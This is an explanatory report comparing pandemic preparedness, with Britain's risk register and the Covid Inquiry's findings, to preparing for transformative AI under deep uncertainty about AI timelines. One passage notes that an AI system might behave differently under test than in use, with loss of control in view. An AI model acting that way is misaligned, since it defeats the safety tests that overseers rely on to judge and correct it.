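# What pandemic preparedness teaches about preparing for transformative AI

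## How does uncertainty about transformative AI differ from uncertainty about the next pandemic?

Governments and international bodies prepare for pandemics so that they can act quickly when an infectious disease spreads around the world. They do this without knowing which pathogen will come next, when, or how many people it will kill. COVID-19, which the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, tested the arrangements governments had made over the previous decades.

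Governments prepare for pandemics with a few main instruments. Officials use a risk register, a government list of possible emergencies scored by likelihood and impact, to decide what to plan for. Governments also stockpile masks, antiviral drugs and vaccines, and sign standing contracts that pay manufacturers to keep production lines ready for urgent orders. These stocks and contracts are part of a government's advance capacity, which also includes the factories, staff and legal powers it holds ready before an emergency. In exercises, ministers and officials work through an imaginary outbreak to find gaps in their plans. Alert rules set out in advance who must raise the alarm and on what signs. Under the International Health Regulations, for example, a country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may amount to an international emergency.

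Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, trace the term to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers then checked and revised it. The definition specifies the effects of the AI but not what sort of system would produce them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a related term, is defined by ability and means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. An AGI could exist inside one company for some time before it changed much outside.

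A government could use the tools it already has for pandemics to prepare for transformative AI. Whether they would work depends partly on how similar the two kinds of uncertainty are.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" only for cases in which people can work out the odds, either by reasoning, as with dice, or by counting what happened before. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst in the cellar, but he knows from experience roughly how many will, so he can treat the loss as a cost of business. When there is no group of similar past cases, nobody can calculate the odds this way. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

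Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, described a wider condition that they called deep uncertainty. In this condition, experts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, what probabilities to attach to its behaviour, or how to value the outcomes. Two ministers who each hold a firm probability can therefore still face deep uncertainty, if their probabilities are far apart and neither has evidence that would change the other's mind.

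Pandemics and transformative AI are both uncertain, but they fall into different categories under Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty and Lempert's concept of deep uncertainty. This is mostly because forecasters have past pandemics to count but no past cases of transformative AI.

### How researchers estimate the chance of a pandemic

A useful figure for planners is the annual probability of an event, meaning the chance that it arrives in a given year if it has not arrived yet. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) estimates this probability for pandemics from a historical record of 476 epidemics since 1600, including outbreaks of plague, smallpox, cholera and influenza. The record gives the date, duration and number of deaths for 217 of them. The paper measures an epidemic's intensity as deaths divided by the world's population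 and by the epidemic's duration, so that epidemics of different lengths, and from periods with different world populations, can be compared.

They then used the four centuries of data to estimate how much rarer a very bad epidemic is than a mild one, but only the last 20 years to estimate how often new epidemics start. They did this because the yearly number of epidemics has varied a great deal since 1600, so a long average would not reflect current conditions, while the proportions between mild and severe epidemics looked steadier.

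In simplified form, the annual probability of an epidemic that reaches a given intensity is about $\lambda \times S$, where $\lambda$ is the number of new epidemics in a year and $S$ is the share that reach that intensity. With invented numbers, five new epidemics a year and one in 500 as bad as COVID-19 would give 1%. Marani and colleagues also estimate roughly 1% a year for a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 or worse. At that rate, the chance of at least one in $n$ years is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is just under 10% for a decade, 22% for 25 years and close to 40% for 50.

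For moderately bad pandemics, the uncertainty is close to that of Knight's champagne cellar, but the probabilities of the worst pandemics are harder to estimate. Marani and colleagues found that the probability of an epidemic falls slowly as intensity rises, following a power law. Suppose the share of epidemics above intensity $i$ shrinks as $i^{-\alpha}$. A small change in the exponent $\alpha$ then makes a large difference to the estimated probability of extreme epidemics. If $\alpha$ is 1, an epidemic a hundred times as intense as some reference case is a hundred times as rare. If $\alpha$ is 0.7, it is only about 25 times as rare. The exponent is hard to estimate precisely because there have been only a handful of extreme epidemics since 1600, and the death counts for the older ones are rough.

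The world has also changed in ways that the record does not cover. Modern medicine lowers the toll of some diseases, and air travel spreads others faster. Marani and colleagues suggested that environmental change, by bringing people into contact with more animal viruses, could raise the yearly probability of extreme epidemics as much as threefold in the coming decades. No epidemic in the record came from a deliberately engineered pathogen. So pandemic planners face something close to risk for epidemics of moderate severity and something closer to Knightian uncertainty for the most extreme ones. They broadly agree on how epidemics work, though, and nobody disputes that a severe one is bad.

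### Forecasting an event that has no record

Transformative AI has never been developed, so we can't estimate its probability from past frequency, as we can for epidemics. Its closest precedents under Karnofsky's definition are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and two events in about ten thousand years are too few to give a rate useful for planning.

AI forecasters use other evidence, and Sarma and colleagues describe the methods and the flaws in each. Some researchers survey AI experts for dates, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Prediction platforms such as Metaculus pool many people's guesses and score them later. They need an event that a referee can check, which tends to be narrower than "AGI", and this probably makes their dates earlier. Modellers project when computing power will reach some reference point, often an estimate of the brain's capacity,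 but those estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Others extend the trend in measured performance, but this method can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

The newest broad survey comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records on other questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its answers from April and May 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives forecasts at the early end of the range, from the AI Futures Project, a small group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. The dates below are medians, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not.

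| Forecasters | Event | Earlier answer | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (2023) |
| Published AI researchers | Full automation of labour | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) |
| Metaculus users | AGI, by the platform's own test | about 2070 (2020) | about 2033 (early 2026) |
| LEAP experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | none | 2050 (spring 2026) |
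| LEAP superforecasters | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | none | 2047 (spring 2026) |
| Most bullish AI Futures member | AI that makes a company's human researchers dispensable | end of 2028 (August 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) |

The researchers' answers from 2022 and 2023 are now dated, but they are still instructive because the same people, asked in the same year about two events that sound nearly alike, gave dates 69 years apart. Full automation of labour requires employers to install the machines as well as engineers to build them, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

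LEAP defines AGI strictly, as a system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. For the arrival date, if there is one, the median forecasts were a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier.

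These answers convert roughly into annual probabilities, though medians from separate questions do not strictly multiply. A quarter of 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, or a little under 2% a year. The panel also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is a "technology of the century" and agriculture a "technology of the millennium". On average, the experts gave 24% to the agriculture level and 11% to the level above it, or 35% in all, which is about 3% a year. So LEAP's experts, whose timelines are long by current standards, put the annual probability of transformative AI at two or three times that of another COVID-19. They also rated an agriculture-sized change by 2040 as likelier than AGI by 2039. Perhaps they believe AI can transform society without passing the strict test for AGI, or perhaps people do not keep their answers to different questions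 consistent.

Lifland and colleagues put the chance above 50% that a system able to replace a leading company's human researchers will arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is a forecast of a different event, and the effects on society would come later. Even so, no two groups of epidemiologists differ by a factor of fifteen or more on the chance of a pandemic next year.

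The clearest measured trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models on tasks that skilled people have also attempted. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that METR put Claude Opus 4.5's at nearly five hours in December 2025. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a faster recent doubling time of four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set.

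People disagree about how much this tells us about transformative AI. The growth rate seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, varied how METR handles uncertain human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

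It is also uncertain what consequences follow from a given horizon. The AI Futures forecasters had used METR's trend to estimate when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) conceded that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite horizon does, so the forecasters added two other methods. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years of work to one because a new model had impressed him. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, though a faster measured trend explains part of the change.

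The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks this whole approach is misleading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how models perform at work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's for the same models. For the best models available on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's estimate works out at about 12 minutes. Naam addresses the objection that a task inside a company may fail because the request was impossible rather than because the model was weak. His comparison is still a strong reason not to treat benchmark results as a measure of AI's effect on an economy.

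Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress lately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of events and found that superforecasters, the public, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected slower progress, while AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a great unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls guessing in January that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months,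 METR put one model at about 12 hours, with an error range from 5.3 to 66.

Forecasters underestimated what models could do, but that is not a good reason to shift every forecast earlier. Todd found that most forecasters were right about the economy. They expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. Their economic forecasts are the more relevant record for transformative AI, which is by definition a change in the economy and society.

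Transformative AI meets all three parts of Lempert, Popper and Bankes's definition of deep uncertainty. Experts disagree about how the system works. Sarma and colleagues describe one camp that expects larger versions of today's models to reach AGI, another that thinks AGI needs new ideas, and a group of economic sceptics who may accept early dates for AGI but still expect slow change outside the laboratory. The same evidence can also change forecasts on related questions by different amounts. After METR estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was about twice its historical pace, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, greatly shortened his expected time to fully automated AI research. He only moderately raised his expectation of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI would keep accelerating its own improvement, because a shortage of computing power might still hold it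 back.

The table gives the probabilities. On values, 57.5% of LEAP's experts expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, against 42.0% of the public. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports another new survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

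A planner can always average the AI forecasts into one distribution and act on it, as a Bayesian, who treats probability as a degree of belief, would point out. For some decisions that may be good enough. But the average would depend heavily on whom the planner asked, how they worded the question and in which month they asked it. An estimate that shifts by decades for those reasons can't be relied on as the 1% figure is for pandemics. Some planning methods don't require an agreed probability, and they matter more for AI than they did for disease.

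### Differences in the event itself

Better forecasts would not make the two dangers alike, because they differ in what causes them and in how they unfold.

A pandemic usually begins when an animal virus infects someone nobody is monitoring. Laboratory accidents are also possible, but in general no government can know beforehand where to look. Transformative AI, if it comes, will probably come from a few known companies. They need vast amounts of computing power, and Sarma and colleagues put the AI infrastructure spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion a year. This makes preparation much easier in one respect, because a government can inspect, license or question those companies before anything happens. It also means that the probability of transformative AI arriving in a given year depends partly on human choices. Lifland and colleagues make their forecast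 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", a condition that no epidemiologist could attach to a forecast of the next influenza strain. But slowing down is difficult because each company fears that a rival will get there first, and a government that restrains its own companies has to worry about those abroad.

Knowledge about advanced AI is harder to get than knowledge about a new virus. When SARS-CoV-2 appeared, Chinese scientists published its genome in January 2020, and vaccine designers anywhere could begin work within days. Much of the expertise needed to judge an advanced AI system is inside the company that built it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of what even a willing company will disclose. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators unusual access and let them publish their main conclusions, but it redacted most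 of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. It explained that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, since a published method for faster AI research would help everyone trying to speed up. But a government in an AI emergency would have to rely on people who work for the firm at the centre of it. Access would not remove all the uncertainty either, because METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the withheld evidence.

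Some people object to what health ministries spend on pandemic preparedness, but nobody wants a pandemic. AI brings large benefits as well as dangers, so users, investors and whole industries have reason to want it sooner. A false alarm over an outbreak wastes money and disrupts lives for a while, but one over AI could also delay medicines or scientific results. This makes it harder to agree on when to intervene. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still disagree about what to do. AI's benefits also bring companies revenue that a government could tax or tie to safety conditions, whereas a pathogen generates no revenue.

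An outbreak moves fast enough that people can usually agree within weeks that it has begun. Transformative AI may arrive gradually. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when businesses deploy it and when change begins across society. When American factories switched to electricity, the productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. A similar gap would give governments time to watch, correct mistakes and learn from a warning event, meaning a smaller harm or near miss that shows a larger one is possible. But it would also leave them without an obvious starting point, which an alert rule needs. The gap could also be short. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and if AI progress begins to speed up further AI progress, as Davidson thinks possible, the full effect could soon follow the first signs. Governments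 would therefore have to prepare for both slow and fast arrival.

Viruses adapt to countermeasures by blind selection, as when variants of SARS-CoV-2 that escaped existing antibodies outcompeted those that did not, whereas a company can read a rule and plan around it. Sarma and colleagues warn that a legal threshold based on the amount of computing used in training would invite developers to stay just under it, and that any benchmark loses value once developers train towards it. An AI system might itself behave differently under test than in use, which matters most for loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. It is harder to prepare openly and well in advance for AI than for a pandemic, because a safety test may work less well once developers know its contents, while masks work equally well if the stockpile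 is public. Companies can, however, be fined, sued or persuaded, and a government that offers them a reason to cooperate may get their cooperation.

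## Why did Britain's risk register prepare the country for the wrong pandemic?

For epidemics of moderate severity, planners have usable odds, and governments usually act on such odds through a risk register. Britain has kept one since 2005, and in every edition up to the eve of COVID-19, officials named pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency the country faced. By 2019, people in Britain and abroad widely believed that it was among the best-prepared countries in the world. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, concluded that it had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Baroness Hallett, a former judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which can compel witnesses to testify under oath. Her first report covers the years before the virus arrived, with risk assessment in its third chapter.

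### How the register works

The full register, the National Security Risk Assessment, is classified. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, compiles it from other departments' entries. Each department writes about the emergencies it would lead the response to, so the health department covers human disease. Until officials merged the two in 2019, a separate National Risk Assessment covered domestic emergencies. The government also publishes a version for businesses, charities and emergency planners, the National Risk Register. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July and covers 95 risks.

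The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, meaning the worst plausible version once they have excluded very unlikely extremes. The scenario for river flooding, for instance, is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity for several weeks. This gives planners a specific, quantified event. It is not a forecast, and officials score only this scenario, not every form the risk could take.

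They then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen within five years for accidents, natural hazards and disease. For malicious acts such as cyber attacks, they use two years because those threats change faster. Each likelihood score covers a range whose limits are five times those of the score below. The last column of this table converts the five-year figures into annual probabilities.

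| Likelihood score | Chance within five years | Equivalent annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.04% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1–5.6% |
| 5 | over 25% | over 5.6% |

Officials also score the scenario's impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). They consider human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment, and the most severe consequences determine the overall score. The top score has no upper limit. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) uses a similar scale in its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), where any scenario with more than 5,000 deaths gets a 5 for fatalities, so 6,000 deaths and 800,000 deaths get the same score.

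The two scores place each risk on a grid of likelihood against impact. Only acute risks, sudden events that need an emergency response, go through this process. The government assesses chronic risks, including the effects of AI, by a separate method.

A briefing from 2018 shows how the likelihood scale works. When Matt Hancock became health secretary that July, officials told him that the annual probability of an influenza pandemic was 3%, because there had been three in the 20th century. The chance of at least one within five years is one minus the chance of five years in a row without one:

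$$1 - 0.97^5 \approx 0.14$$

On today's scale, 14% falls in the 5–25% band and scores 4, the same score the government gives the pandemic risk in the 2026 register.

The briefing paired the 3% with a worst case of 750,000 deaths, but the two numbers are for different events. The 3% covers any influenza pandemic, including mild ones, and in the past century only the 1918 pandemic was as deadly as the worst case. The full 2019 entry, which the Inquiry later published as the Department of Health and Social Care's *Influenza-type Disease Pandemic* (2024), gives an annual probability of 3–4% for any influenza pandemic and 1–2% (about 5–10% over five years) for the worst case. A minister who multiplied the numbers in the briefing would have got an average of 22,500 deaths a year. The 2019 figures give a little over half that. Either way, the score on today's scale is 4, because the band is so wide.

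The length of the period assessed also affects the score. In 2014 officials put the chance of the influenza worst case at about 1 in 20 over five years and scored it 4. In 2019 they assessed it over two years and scored it 3. The department noted that the stated likelihood had fallen only because the period was shorter.

### Two scenarios for human epidemics

Officials built the influenza worst case from the record of past pandemics. They assumed that half the population would fall ill, that 4% of the sick would need hospital care and that 2.5% of the sick would die. In a UK population of 65.6 million, that meant 32.8 million ill, 1.3 million in hospital and 820,000 dead. They left out the effect of countermeasures because it would depend on the virus.

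The earlier figure of 750,000 deaths came from the same calculation. The Department of Health's 2014 entry, *Influenza type disease (pandemic)* (2024), warned that combining the highest illness rate with the highest death rate could mislead. Officials kept the result as the basis for national planning but told local planners to prepare for up to 300,000 deaths.

The register's only other scenario for an epidemic among people was an "emerging infectious disease" other than influenza. Officials based it on severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that infected about 8,000 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 before health workers contained it. The two scenarios compare as follows in the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) and its supporting papers.

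| | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| People ill in the UK | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Deaths in the UK | 820,000 | 200 |
| Overall impact score | 5 | 3 |
| Effect of control measures | none assumed | basic contact tracing contains the outbreak |
| Confidence | high | low |
| What the country would need | disease surveillance, stockpiles, plans for extra patients and deaths, cover for absent staff | contact tracers, protective equipment, quarantine facilities, isolation units |

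COVID-19 spread on the scale of the influenza scenario, but controlling it required the contact tracers and quarantine facilities that officials had listed only for an outbreak of 2,000 people. Even with a national lockdown, it killed about 51,000 people in the UK in its first six months, by UKHSA's figures.

Officials had recorded their doubts about the smaller scenario. In the 2016 assessment, they judged with low confidence that a new infection was unlikely to spread widely in the UK (Cabinet Office, 2024). In 2019 they wrote that a new airborne pathogen might not behave like earlier ones. Despite these doubts, they did not write a scenario for a disease other than influenza with a death toll between 200 and 820,000.

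### The Inquiry's five flaws

Hallett found five flaws in this approach to risk. One of them, the reliance on a single scenario, gave rise to the phrase "the wrong pandemic". Officials assumed that influenza could represent every disease able to cause a pandemic, so they in effect told the rest of government that it did not need to prepare separately for anything else on that scale. They had less support for this than the register suggested. In 2013 the government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had advised that another outbreak like SARS was likely, but that nobody could yet estimate its probability or impact more precisely. The health department still used SARS as its only model.

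From 2008 to 2019, officials also repeatedly wrote in the assessments that a national plan for SARS existed. The Inquiry asked for it and received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for their own parts of the response. Hallett was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed.

Another flaw was that officials planned to cope with a pandemic and gave little thought to stopping one. In the 2014 entry they wrote that an influenza virus would inevitably spread, and that local measures "cannot be relied on as a way to 'buy time'". This was reasonable for influenza. Symptoms appear one to three days after infection, so tracers have very little time to find a patient's contacts before those contacts infect others. But a government that expects half the population to fall ill whatever it does will spend its money on antiviral drugs, vaccine contracts and mortuary space,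 and will see little use for a large tracing service. Hancock called the assumption a failure of doctrine. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He thought officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that the country also needed a plan in case every attempt to stop one failed.

In 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister that officials used the risk assessment fairly well to handle emergencies and clear up afterwards, but unevenly to prevent them. He repeated the point twice in 2014 and told the Inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". In 2017 the board overseeing the next assessment discussed covering prevention too, and decided that this should not make the document less agile.

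Officials also assessed each emergency largely on its own, although one emergency can set off others and the response can do harm too. During COVID-19 the government closed much of the economy to protect health, then borrowed heavily to support people's incomes, which left less money for public services later. GDP fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. The register did not assess such measures, because officials had assumed that countermeasures would not be used or would not work. So nobody had examined how much harm a lockdown would do or whom it would hurt most. Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, warned in July 2019 that the method did not capture links between risks well. The director of the Cabinet Office team that produced the register agreed that the team should look into this, but the pandemic began within months.

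The assessments also paid too little attention to slow-moving weaknesses, above all the health of the population. A virus kills more people where many already have heart disease, diabetes or obesity, and Britain's health had stopped improving before 2020 while the health gap between rich and poor had widened. The main guidance on emergencies listed only children, pregnant women and people with mobility or mental health problems as vulnerable, and left out poverty, ethnicity and crowded housing. Local services therefore had no agreed way to identify many of the people whom COVID-19 and the lockdowns hit hardest. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland could have tailored the assessment to their own populations, but none did so adequately. Scottish officials, for example, took the UK assessment and swapped in Scotland's population figures.

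The remaining flaw was that officials did not connect the risk assessment to what the country could do. This explains most directly why Britain lacked testing and tracing. Hallett recommends that planners start from a risk and build the government capability needed to prevent it or respond to it. They should also assess how large the risk is given the capabilities the country already has. Under this method, the lack of a large-scale system to test, trace and isolate people would have raised the register's estimate of pandemic risk, and building one would have lowered it. But officials assessed the influenza scenario as if no countermeasure worked, so adding tracers could not have changed its score. In March 2020 ministers ended contact tracing in the community, partly because there were too few tests.

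### The officials' defence

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office team responsible for the register from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that no government could reasonably plan for everything that might happen. The system aimed to identify the capabilities the country needed and then adapt them quickly to whatever occurred. She said that writing several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many people and that her team "did not realistically have the capacity".

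The register's designers grouped risks by their common consequences, such as mass casualties or lost electricity, because they never intended a separate plan for every emergency. For each consequence, they set a planning assumption from the worst case on the list. The Cabinet Office gives an example with invented numbers. If a public disorder could injure 50 people, an industrial accident 200, a terrorist attack 400 and a flood 1,000, planners should prepare for 1,000 casualties, and the preparation will serve for all four. The method also gives some protection against emergencies nobody has thought of.

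Planning for the largest scenario works well for coping capacity, such as hospital beds, because capacity that meets the largest need also covers smaller ones. A tracing service is different because it reduces the number of casualties, and the number expected without it does not determine how large the service should be. The planning assumption of 820,000 excess deaths came from the influenza scenario, so planners prepared for more deaths than COVID-19 caused. They did not prepare measures to reduce the number of deaths, because those measures had no effect in the influenza scenario.

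The officials were also right about influenza. Hallett accepts that it "was – and remains – the greatest risk" among pandemics, and experts across the Western world had given the same advice. A government with money for only one pandemic scenario would have been sensible to choose it. She also accepts that no government can foresee everything, but she rejects the argument, put to her by the health department and others, that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable expectation. SARS and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, had appeared since 2002, so a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable, and she calls its absence from the register a fundamental error.

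### Would more scenarios have been enough?

Deirdre Hine warned about the single scenario ten years before COVID-19. In her 2010 review of Britain's response to swine flu, a mild influenza pandemic, she worried that people would read a reasonable worst case as a prediction. The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the register's method for the Cabinet Office in 2021. *Building resilience*, the public version of that review, advises planners to use a range of scenarios for each risk, which helps them see what different capabilities they might need. Hallett also recommends replacing single worst cases with a wider range of scenarios.

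Officials included three variations on the worst case in the 2019 influenza entry. In the most severe, 10% of the sick die instead of 2.5%, which brings deaths to 3.28 million. A moderate version, modelled on the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, has 65,600 deaths. In the third, antiviral drugs reduce the death rate to 1%, for 328,000 deaths. All three concern influenza, and the drugs are the only countermeasure in them. Officials wrote that school closures, transport restrictions and limits on gatherings would become more likely in the most severe variation, but they did not add any of these to the list of things the country should be ready to do, which stayed the same across all three.

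The choice of scenarios therefore matters more than their number. A useful second scenario would have required different things of the government, for example a virus with a longer incubation period, which gives contact tracers more time to work. The register's rules on likelihood probably did not stop officials from including one. Hallett notes that in 2019 they ruled out a scenario as too unlikely only if they put its odds below 1 in 100,000 for the coming year or two, and a coronavirus pandemic seems unlikely to have fallen below that after SARS and MERS. Officials left it out mainly because they thought influenza could represent it.

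Germany had written the right kind of scenario. In 2012 its federal government analysed a pandemic for its yearly report on risks to the population, in work led by the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency. The scientists invented a coronavirus called Modi-SARS, which passes from wild animals to people at markets in Asia and reaches Germany with travellers. The authorities isolate patients, quarantine contacts, close schools and cancel large events, but the disease still comes in three waves over three years before a vaccine is ready, and at least 7.5 million people die. The scientists also foresaw that masks and other protective equipment would run short, because hospitals kept small stocks and manufacturers could not meet the sudden demand.

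The German government sent the report to parliament in January 2013, and little seems to have followed at federal level. The states run most disaster protection and public health, and the analysis did not oblige them to buy anything. When COVID-19 arrived, Germany had no national reserve of protective equipment, and in March 2020 its hospitals and doctors' surgeries ran short of masks, much as British ones did. The federal cabinet agreed in June to create a reserve. Germany tested far more people than Britain in the first weeks, but probably more because it had many laboratories and a test that scientists in Berlin had developed in January than because of the 2012 scenario.

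The German case suggests that a good scenario achieves little if nobody has to act on it, which is Hallett's point about connecting risk to capability. It is only one case, and the scenario may have been easy to set aside because it was far deadlier than COVID-19 and was expected only once in 100 to 1,000 years.

The Academy wanted to discourage this kind of reasoning when it advised planners to focus on impact and preparedness and rely less on likelihood. One reason is that planners can estimate likelihood more confidently for some risks than for others, so a ranking by likelihood compares good numbers with guesses. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, gave the Inquiry another reason, which is that very unlikely events with huge impacts will still have those impacts if they happen.

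A government cannot prepare for every catastrophe it can imagine, and it usually chooses among them by likelihood. The Academy would have planners ask which capabilities are missing and which decisions they would regret least. These questions are easier to answer when several scenarios call for the same thing. Staff who can trace contacts are useful against a coronavirus, Ebola or measles, so planners can see their value without knowing which disease will come first. When a measure helps in only one scenario, it is hard to decide whether to fund it over others without some judgement of how likely that scenario is.

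### The register since COVID-19

The Academy's 2021 review made 13 recommendations, and the government has adopted some of them. In the 2022 assessment, officials replaced the influenza scenario with a pandemic caused by any pathogen. But the numbers have barely changed. The Cabinet Office describes an unmitigated respiratory pandemic in which 4% of people with symptoms need hospital care and 2.5% die, the same rates as in the 2014 influenza scenario. With half the population ill, about 840,000 people would die, the figure the Department of Health and Social Care quotes from the 2025 register in its new pandemic strategy. The published worst case is still a single scenario with no countermeasures, although the strategy plans for different routes of transmission.

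UKHSA's June 2026 assessment goes further and includes a coronavirus pandemic alongside the influenza one. The coronavirus scenario has 10 million confirmed infections and 100,000 deaths in the first year, and it allows for testing, social distancing and a vaccine that takes about three months to develop. UKHSA still assesses nearly every risk in isolation. The UK government (2025) said it would review the register's method from late 2025 and consider how to give additional scenarios more prominence. It had also begun work with the Academy on a pilot that starts from the country's capabilities and tests them against a broader range of scenarios.

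The guide to the 2026 register calls the pandemic risk "Disease X", the World Health Organization's term for a future pandemic from an unknown pathogen. UKHSA decided against a separate entry for Disease X in its own assessment because it did not think the method suited an entirely hypothetical threat. The Cabinet Office can score such a threat only by using illness and death rates from past pandemics, and there are no past cases of transformative AI to use.

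## How do national risk registers treat AI?

The British government classes AI as a chronic risk, one that does harm slowly over years. Officials therefore do not write a worst-case scenario for it the way they do for a pandemic or a flood, though they do mention that AI makes other emergencies worse. China has named AI in its national emergency plan, and the United States has studied it as a possible global catastrophe.

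### What the chronic label changes

The UK register scores only acute risks, which are sudden events. In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK government describes chronic risks as continuous risks that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. The guide's examples are climate change, antimicrobial resistance (germs becoming harder to kill with drugs) and "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence".

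When UK officials class a risk as acute, the lead department writes a scenario for it and must make sure that plans exist for the emergency and the recovery, according to the *Resilience Action Plan: 2026 Implementation Report* (UK government, 2026). The government takes its planning assumptions from these scenarios and checks its readiness against them. For each catastrophic risk, it also keeps a central plan that divides the work between the Cabinet Office and the lead department.

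The UK government covers chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science published in July 2025. It covers 26 risks, from biodiversity loss to fraud. Officials judged that the usual probability-based method works less well for systemic, long-lasting risks, so they reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. They did not score the risks. The measures they list for each risk are examples and may not be current policy.

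| | Acute risk | Chronic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What officials write | One worst-case scenario with numbers | A summary of the evidence, likely short-term trends and longer-term uncertainties |
| Scores | Likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5 | None |
| Who is responsible | A lead department for each risk | The AI entry names no department |
| Planning that follows | National planning assumptions and departmental plans | Nothing compulsory |
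| Next update | Rolling | A new edition before the end of this Parliament, which can last until 2029 |

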